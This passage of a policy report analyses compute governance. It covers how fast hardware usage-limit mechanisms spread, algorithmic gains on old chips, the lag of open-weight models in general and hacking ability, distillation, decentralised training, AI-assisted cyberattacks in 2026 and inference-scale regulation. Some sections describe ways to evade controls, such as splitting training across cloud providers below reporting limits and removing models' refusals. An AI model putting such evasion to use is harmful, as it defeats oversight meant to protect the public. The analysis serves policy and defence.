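The lead time of 5.5 to 8 years given earlier for hardened usage limits includes four years for the new chips to spread. At g = 2.6, four years would bring coverage to 98%. If a government accepted 85% coverage, the chips would need only two years to spread, and the total would fall to 3.5 to 6 years. A programme that began in December 2026 would then reach that level between mid-2030 and the end of 2032.

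Starting late has a cost that the formula hides. The next table assumes a stock of 50 million at the start of 2027, growth of 2.6-fold a year and no retirements:

| Every new chip has the mechanism from | H100-equivalents without it | Share covered at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50 million | 94% |
| Start of 2028 | 130 million | 85% |
| Start of 2029 | 340 million | 62% |

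A mechanism that starts in 2027 covers 94% of the world's computing power in 2030, and one that starts in 2029 reaches the same share in 2032. But the two-year delay makes the stock of chips without the mechanism almost seven times as large, and that stock shrinks only as chips wear out or somebody removes them. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the same delay would slightly more than double that stock, but a mechanism that started in 2029 would cover only 33% of computing power at the start of 2030.

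### Whether every new chip would carry it

The formula counts from the sale of the last chip without the mechanism, which could be some time after the sale of the first chip with it. Nvidia's change from its Hopper generation to Blackwell suggests how long that overlap might last. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell chips made up about 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 and 95% in the third quarter of 2025. Customers switched quickly because the new chips were much faster. A mechanism built into a chip like that would spread with it, but if the same chip were also sold without the mechanism, customers might keep buying that version for years.

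Nvidia supplies just over 60% of the total, so Google, Amazon and AMD would also have to include the mechanism. All three are American companies, so they fall under one government. Huawei is harder to bring in, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A mechanism that every designer except Huawei adopted could therefore reach more than 96% of the new computing power that these five designers sell. If only a fraction c of new computing power has the mechanism, the covered share is c times the result of the formula, and it can never exceed c.

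An agreement without Huawei's chips would cover almost all of the world's computing power but miss much of the computing power in China, the country that the United States most wants to check. In the third quarter of 2025, Huawei sold about 132,000 H100-equivalents, while sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, came to under 3,000.

### What the old chips can do

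The calculation so far leaves out better algorithms, which will let the owner of an old chip do more with it each year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years the old stock can do training that would take S × ((1 − d) × a)^t of computing power with today's methods. With no retirements, the same chips can do 27 times as much after three years if a = 3, and 216 times as much if a = 6.

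Estimates of *a* differ widely. *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page that collects them, includes a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3), based on language models' results on standard tests. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold using an updated method. The range Barnett cites goes up to 60-fold.

| Yearly gain (a) | Gain after 3 years | H100s that can then do what 25,000 do now |
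|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6-fold | 4,300 |
| 3 | 27-fold | 930 |
| 6 | 216-fold | 120 |
| 60 | 216,000-fold | 1 |

The last column starts from 25,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in nearly four months by the earlier calculation. If progress is sixfold a year, the 120 chips needed three years later would fit in a small room. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of computation below which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to stop working first, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

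The gains on old chips may be smaller than the table suggests. All these rates describe training, and they come from developers who kept buying newer and larger clusters. Josephson found that the most valuable improvements help most at large scale, so somebody with 120 old chips would probably gain less. New methods may also rely on memory or number formats that old chips lack. However, someone with a small cluster can start from a model that anybody can download instead of repeating the original training.

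Both calculations are correct. At the start of 2030, the 50 million H100-equivalents sold before 2027 would make up 6% of the world's computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, those chips could do as much training as 1.35 billion H100s using today's methods, which is more than the entire 2030 stock (about 880 million) could do with today's methods. This happens whenever a is larger than g. But the owners of new chips have the better algorithms too, so the old chips keep falling behind the frontier even as they become more capable.

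### Which goals depend on the share

Governing large-scale use depends mostly on the share of computing power that a mechanism covers. If a government wants to know who is running millions of AI workers, or to limit how many they run, the chips without a mechanism matter roughly in proportion to their number. Chips with 6% of the world's computing power can do about 6% of the work, or less if they are old and run agents inefficiently. Better algorithms let every chip do more work, so that proportion stays much the same. Competition between states is similar, because it depends on how much computing power a country has compared with its rivals.

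Slowing AI-driven research requires the mechanism to cover a high share of computing power, but even that may not be enough. Most old chips belong to large companies, some of which are leading AI developers or supply them. If the five biggest owners still have 71% of the stock at the end of 2026, they will hold about 35 million H100-equivalents without the mechanism. If only new chips enforced a limit, a developer could move its experiments to old ones. That could defeat the limit in the first year or two, when old chips are still a large part of the total. The owners are easy to find, so a government could also use audits and the law to apply the limit to their old chips.

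Keeping a particular capability out of everyone's hands depends on the absolute amount of computing power left outside the mechanism. Someone who wants a model that can help design a pathogen needs enough chips to train or run it, whether those chips are 6% of the world's computing power or 0.0006%. The rising share that the mechanism covers is therefore misleading here, because the old chips outside it become more dangerous each year even as their share falls.

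Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, accept this limit. They propose a form of attestation that attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. Malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but Aarne and Petrie think the system could govern the most powerful models, which they expect to cause the largest risks. That seems right for risks that only the newest models pose, but it is less reassuring for a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. A model that could help with a pathogen in 2027 could still do so in 2030, when much better models exist and training it takes far fewer chips.

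How much of the world's computing power a mechanism must cover depends on what the parties to an international agreement promise. If they promise never to train a model above a fixed capability, one hidden cluster large enough to train such a model is enough to break the promise, and the size needed shrinks every year. If they promise to keep their total computing power roughly equal, a hidden cluster matters only if it is large compared with the declared ones.

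### Options for chips without the mechanism

A software or firmware update could probably add some mechanisms, such as location reporting, to recent Nvidia chips. This could raise coverage much faster than sales of new chips would, but an owner with something to hide would have a reason to refuse the update.

Registration is the simplest way to deal with chips the mechanism doesn't cover. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations. Aarne and Petrie want to register AI chips that lack the secure processor and to stop anyone from stockpiling them at unregistered sites. A company that declared its chips would still need checking, since a register lists where each chip should be but gives little information about how it is used.

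Governments can also start a register of chips years before the mechanism is ready. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only among those sold earlier. The stock of unlocated chips therefore stops growing when tracking begins, even if chips without the mechanism are still being sold. If tracking began in 2027 and the mechanism in 2029, about 290 million of the 340 million H100-equivalents without the mechanism would already be on the register. Researchers at Epoch AI used public information and analysts' estimates to trace 78% of the stock at the end of 2025 to named companies, so a government that could demand sales records should be able to trace more.

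Consolidation means moving chips into a limited number of monitored sites. Only one of the eight proposals includes it. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these sites, and the power could be cut as a last resort. The market has already produced some of this concentration. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The chips in small sites would be the hardest to move, and their owners would lose direct control of them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the measures' technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

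Monitoring from outside the chip works with any chip, however old. Inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Four of the eight proposals include devices that monitor a chip from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten think such methods might make up for the missing security features in old chips, but consider it an open question whether they can cover every case. Where they cannot, the agreement could require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

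Governments could also buy old chips back, an option missing from the categories in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs about $25,000 new and a B200, a Blackwell chip, about $37,000, or $15,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with smaller or unknown owners at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $50 billion to $84 billion, less than a tenth of the yearly capital spending on AI. Used chips might be cheaper, but buying this many would push the price up.

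Algorithmic progress would soon make up for the computing power removed by even a large buy-back. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, destroying half of the old stock offsets less than eight months of progress. If they become six times as efficient, it offsets less than five. To keep the old stock from becoming more capable, governments would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining chips every year at the slower rate and five-sixths at the faster one. A buy-back would do more to reduce the number of small sites that inspectors have to visit, but anyone who wanted chips for a secret project could refuse to sell.

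## Measured spread: how fast capabilities reach others and what chip controls can delay

As better methods reduce the number of chips a capability requires, smaller developers will gain capabilities that only the largest have today. Some developers publish the weights of strong models, so anyone can download and run them. People can use closed models only through a service the developer controls. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough guide to how long a new capability stays with a few companies.

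### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least as well 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

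The measured lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow daily until somebody publishes a better model. There is no obvious long-term trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier.

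Other studies have used different tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, according to The Decoder. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

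| Source | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
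| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's of six to seven are compatible, partly because they concern different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Epoch AI's result, and Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability by removing security-related material from its training data (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

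The two figures also concern different skills. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. Closed models leapt ahead in that skill in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. After a leap like that, the lag in months keeps growing until an open-weight model catches up, even if open-weight models are improving steadily. The gap can be very different for other hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits.

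Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Most of the figures also measure time from a closed model's release. Laboratories use their best models internally before that, so a capability stays with a single company for longer than the table suggests.

### Cheaper training

A follower can train its own model once better methods have made that affordable. Chip controls directly affect this route, because the follower needs chips for both the training and the experiments before it. Recent open-weight models still took a lot of computing power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation used for post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) similarly quotes Z.ai as attributing all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training.

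The delay from a chip control is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose that the control divides a developer's computing power by k, and let a again be the yearly gain from better methods. The developer then reaches the capability later by

ln k / ln a years

| Cut in computing power | Delay if a = 3 | Delay if a = 6 | Delay if a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2 months |
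| To a tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| To a hundredth | 50 months | 31 months | 13 months |

This assumes that the developer learns the better methods as soon as anyone else does, and that its stock of chips stops growing. If its stock still grew 2.6-fold a year under the control, as the world's does, losing half its chips would delay it by only four months at a = 3. The delay would be longer if the chip shortage also kept it from running experiments and finding its own methods.

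By this calculation, the measured lags are surprisingly short. A four-month lag corresponds to having 1.4 times less computing power at a = 3, or 1.8 times less at a = 6, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that this sort of advantage had not given closed models a growing lead, according to a summary by the site 4o4-ai. One explanation is that the leaders use much of their computing power to serve customers. Another is that followers save computation by copying.

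More efficient computing helps the leaders too. In a paper first published in 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, in which each developer can do more with the computing power it already has. Suppose a capability takes 100 units of computing power, and the leader has 100 units while a follower has 10. If methods become ten times as efficient, the follower can reach that capability. But the leader's 100 units can now do what used to take 1,000, so the leader may already have something better.

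Pilz and colleagues conclude that whoever has the most compute will tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments would therefore know where to look for early warnings and would have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. This reasoning still applies after the first transformative system appears, provided that more compute still produces more capability.

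The effect of a chip control also depends on whose chips it restricts. Restricting only the followers lengthens their lag behind the leader, while slowing everyone equally delays dangerous capabilities, though they may spread just as quickly once they exist. Defenders who need the leader's model to find weaknesses before attackers do would benefit from a longer lag, while people who need time for other preparations, such as passing a law, could benefit from either a longer lag or a later arrival.

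### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had improved several much smaller models by distilling its R1 model, using about 800,000 examples. One of them did better than a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

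Chip controls only weakly limit a developer that copies a model by distillation, because training on the original model's answers avoids much of the trial and error that the original needed. Those answers come from chips that the leader owns or rents, through accounts that the leader can inspect, limit or close, so customer checks can act earlier than a limit on the copier's chips. The leader can also keep a model for internal use, so that outsiders have nothing to distil.

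When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can download the model instead of reproducing it. Chip controls can slow the developer's training before release and limit large-scale use afterwards, but they cannot stop people from downloading the weights or running a few copies. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI models of a year earlier or less.

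Serving the public takes far more chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko (2026), *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot was already planning to publish the weights within days, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips. Publishing weights can therefore get around a chip shortage at one company, but not a worldwide shortage.

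A developer that publishes a model's weights also can no longer enforce safeguards such as monitoring or banning users. Even the refusals trained into a model are often easy to remove. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had few refusals to remove, since it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

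Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the same freedom in secret. Limits on the thief's chips act only when the thief runs or modifies the model, but features in the victim's data centre could help prevent the theft. Chips can keep weights encrypted whenever they are outside the processor, and a data centre can limit how fast data leaves it. At one megabit a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about three months. A site that serves many customers has to send data out much faster, so this limit suits internal research sites better. The limit would be most valuable once a laboratory had a model that other states badly wanted, which may be after the first transformative system exists.

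### Training across many sites

Developers can also spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Companies do this partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In decentralised training, many people or firms pool their chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

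In ordinary training, the chips must exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, which often reduces communication by a factor of up to 500. By 2025, start-ups had used such methods to train models with about ten billion parameters at sites on different continents. In one run, the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size.

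Later work remains small in scale. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) split a model into blocks so that no participant needs to hold all of it. On a single machine, their small text model reached a loss of 1.36, close to the 1.32 from conventional training (lower is better). A run over the public internet reached 1.81. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

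Spreading the work does not reduce the number of chips needed, so export controls still affect this route. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with vast numbers of chips to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful new method themselves. Spreading the work does weaken controls that depend on finding big sites or on cloud companies noticing a big customer. A developer could divide one run among several cloud providers and stay below the reporting limit at each. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assigning the search to intelligence agencies, but warns that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

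### The adaptation buffer

Chip controls can slow the spread of capabilities through most of these routes but cannot fully block any of them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that governments should therefore concentrate on using the delay well. There is usually some time between a leading developer showing that a capability is possible and that capability becoming widespread, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Toner thinks that permanently stopping a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the number of chips needed for it keeps falling.

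AISI applies much the same idea to hacking under the name "preparation time". Defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. There is evidence that defenders can use this time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026.

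But a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The useful part of the buffer is therefore shorter than the lag between models. It starts when defenders get access to the leading model, which may be after the model is completed, and they must get their fixes to users before attackers catch up.

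### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to AI models without permission. One such tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

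The timing fits the view that open-weight models helped. GLM-5.2 came out in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Yet some of the attackers bought resold access instead, and the attack software may matter as much as the model. The NCSC published nothing that separates these causes. As recently as 3 November, British officials said experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities AI was uncovering.

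The attacks are also an imperfect test of whether capabilities can be contained. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The low price of such attacks makes them hard to stop by limiting chips. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. Even if chip controls made computation ten times as expensive, an attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500. That would not deter a criminal who expected a large ransom, though it could matter to one attacking a hundred thousand small businesses in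 the hope that a few would pay.

The next test may be harder for defenders. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, attackers could download a comparable model in June or July 2027. They might have to wait longer, as AISI cautions that the lag measured so far does not predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' recent leaps.

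### Preventing, delaying or shrinking misuse

Chip controls cannot stop people from misusing a model that is already public if they need few chips to do harm with it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users. That is right for what GLM-5.2 could do at the time, but less convincing for abilities that only closed models have, because someone still has to train the open-weight model that will copy them.

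Limiting the chips available to companies that publish their models could delay that training, but not soon. Grunewald estimates that a restriction on finished chips starting in December 2026 would affect models between late 2027 and mid-2029. That would be too late to slow attackers who catch up in mid-2027, but it could still delay the spread of later capabilities. Earlier export controls may account for part of today's lag, although nobody has measured how much.

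Restricting only China would help less than the lead of Chinese open-weight models suggests. If all Chinese open-weight models disappeared, Ergo would become the best downloadable model, and by Raschka's measure the lag would rise from about three months to six. For chip controls to add much more delay than that, a government would have to limit American publishers as well. Companies can act faster through their release decisions. According to Axios, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August. Moonshot removed security data without needing a rule about chips.

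An extra three months of lag could be valuable if defenders work quickly. Suppose they use the best closed models to remove a fifth of the remaining exploitable flaws each month. After three months 51% of the flaws are left, and after six months 26%, so doubling the lag from three months to six roughly halves what attackers can use. If defenders remove only 2% a month, the extra three months reduce the remaining flaws from 94% to 89%. The real rate is unknown, new software brings new flaws, and some organisations never install updates.

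A longer lag would also apply to each new capability, including those that appear after the first transformative system. This is perhaps the best reason to think a chip control can be worth having even if it is introduced late and some chips get past it. Its value would depend on the threat. Software companies can fix a flaw within days, but preparing for a new pathogen may mean building vaccine factories, and six months would only be enough to start.

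The delay also hurts defenders. People can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending private data to an AI company, and safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. During the delay, anyone without access to a closed model of similar quality would lose these benefits, so a government that lengthened the lag would have good reason to give defenders such access first.

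## Use at scale: governing AI by how much of it is run

Once people have a model's weights, the number of copies they can run depends on their chips. With a handful, they can ask the model questions or give it one long task, while tens of thousands would let them use it like the staff of a large research institute. Epoch AI reports that developers with little compute find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. It also reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

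Unlike a limit on training, a limit on use can come after the model exists, because it applies every time somebody runs the model.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, could break down and produce infinite speeds. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can, 88 hours after the first agents started work, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That makes 880,000 agent-hours, so if the work divided perfectly, ten agents running the same model would have needed 88,000 hours, or about ten years.

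The agents' output gives a rough idea of the cost. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting the cost in the "millions of dollars".

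At $2 per chip-hour, $6.5 million would rent about 37,000 H100s for 88 hours. The true number of chips could be lower, because public prices include a profit margin, or higher, because the agents used an unreleased model that may cost more to run than Astra.

| Agents | Time for 880,000 agent-hours | H100s at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 37,000 |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 3,700 |
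| 100 | 1 year | 370 |
| 10 | 10 years | 37 |

Every row costs the same $6.5 million, so whether a project takes four days or ten years depends on how many chips it can use at once. Someone with enough money would only need to rent the chips for four days.

The calculation assumes that about 10,000 agents worked the whole time, but OpenAI moved some over from other problems partway through. It also assumes that ten agents would waste the same share of their effort as 10,000. Large groups duplicate work and follow many dead ends at once, while a small group can learn from each failure before trying again. Ten agents might therefore have needed much less than ten years. They might also have failed altogether, if success depended on trying very different approaches side by side.

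No one would use the same model for ten years, either. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model during the 88 hours. If better models and software let each agent do three times as much every year, ten agents would finish in about two years and three months.

Other things mattered besides the number of agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, which ten agents could work in about three weeks. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, gave the agents the Euler result and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

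Some human work may also be missing from the count. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians studying related problems, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### Two places to use more inference

Navier–Stokes is an extreme case of inference scaling, which means getting better results by running a model for longer or running more copies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if developers gained little from larger pretraining runs and put most of their extra compute into inference instead. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, and suggests a rule of thumb:

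equivalent pretraining = actual pretraining × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵, would perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference. However, many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and the benefits are largest for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

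The consequences depend on where the extra inference goes. If it goes into deployment and each task needs 100 times as much, the chips that trained a model could run only 1% as many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that they could run millions, so the number would fall to tens of thousands. The first human-level systems might cost more per hour than people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they changed the economy. Anyone who stole a model's weights would still have to pay to run it, and the same expense would make open-weight models less useful to the public and less dangerous.

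If the extra inference goes into training, AI may start to improve itself. A developer lets a model think about problems for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeats the process with that model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Within 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days it could play at roughly professional level without looking ahead.

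Ord is unsure whether this would work for general models, since progress might stall after a few rounds. If it did work, transformative AI could come sooner, and a company could make its best model far more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ord writes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research finding that the AI Act does cover systems used inside companies, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how to apply the Act's duties to inference.

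Expensive deployment would leave time to introduce controls after the supposed deadline, the arrival of the first human-level system. Self-improvement during training would shorten the time before that system arrives.

### How companies divide their computing power

Company accounts show roughly how much compute goes to customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

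| Company and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

The share of compute used to serve customers rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, so there is no clear industry-wide shift toward deployment or training. The companies also account for this compute differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies serve its models, while OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's share would look larger if its accounts had included that compute, as Anthropic's do.

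The R&D share also includes much more than training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments, synthetic training data and models that companies never release. Producing synthetic data and doing reinforcement learning both require running a model, so accounts that separate only R&D from customer use can't show how much inference is used for training.

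Other evidence suggests that this amount is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A plan in a prospectus is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows what the company intends to use its chips for.

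Ord's hopes for the deployment branch have only partly come true. At public prices, the Navier–Stokes agents cost about $7 an hour each, far less than a mathematician. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than a mathematician's, but the price did not stop OpenAI from using thousands of agents.

A shortage of chips may be a stronger limit than price. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Open-weight models pose less danger when used for projects the size of Navier–Stokes, because few people who download a model have 37,000 H100s. They are still dangerous when used for hacking, because a single attack takes far less compute.

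### What a government could regulate

Governments could set rules about who rents large amounts of computing power, which models may run, how many copies may run, and what tasks they may do. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms that work at the stage of inference and rates 15 of them as deployable today, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. Grouped by what they would help to govern, the main ones are:

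| What to govern | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents capacity | Verified accounts with traceable requests; access licences for each customer | Deployable |
| Which model runs | Proof from protected hardware of which model is running | Near-term, 2 to 3 years |
| Which model runs | A certificate for each output; mathematical proof of the computation | Needs research, 5 to 10 years |
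| How many copies run | Token counts for each request; rate limits for each account | Deployable |
| How many copies run | Electricity use for each request | Speculative |
| For what tasks | Output filters; permissions for agents' actions; inspection of a model's reasoning | Deployable |

A mechanism counts as "deployable" here if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, whether or not the mechanism would withstand someone trying to cheat. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

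Cloud companies and AI developers already count tokens and limit accounts to bill customers and prevent abuse, so a government could build on those systems soon after a dangerous model appeared. Proving to an outsider which model was running would be much harder.

Rules about renting compute would have to work quickly, because a monthly report on large customers could arrive weeks after an 88-hour project had finished. A provider would need to check customers before they rented, or send an alert as soon as their use passed a set level. The rules would also have to cover more than the best-known AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, leaving plenty for others to rent. Customers in other countries raise further difficulties, which a US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips tries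 to address.

A limit on copies could take the form of a limit on tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 25 million tokens a minute, and a provider that meters every request would notice that volume from one account. As with training, a customer could divide the work among several providers, so the providers would have to verify customers' identities and compare records.

A government could regulate how AI developers divide their chips among different uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, classify it by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.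 Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to switch chips hosted by a cloud partner from serving its models to research, which makes one kind of cheating harder.

How well such rules work depends on who is trying to get around them. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against one with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, because it can ignore the filters, logs and quotas of commercial platforms. Ansari still gives rate limits partial credit in that case, arguing that a state must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems doubtful for a state with large data centres of its own.

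Separate filters and account limits may still work against people who have removed a model's built-in safeguards, as long as someone else runs the platform. They do not work against people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, so export controls and chip registers matter most for that group.

### Harms that need scale and harms that do not

The main objection to governing AI by how much of it people run is that a few copies of a model on a few chips are enough to cause some harms. A limit that let ordinary people and companies use AI at all would also allow those few copies.

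| Harm | Amount of AI needed | What a limit on scale could do |
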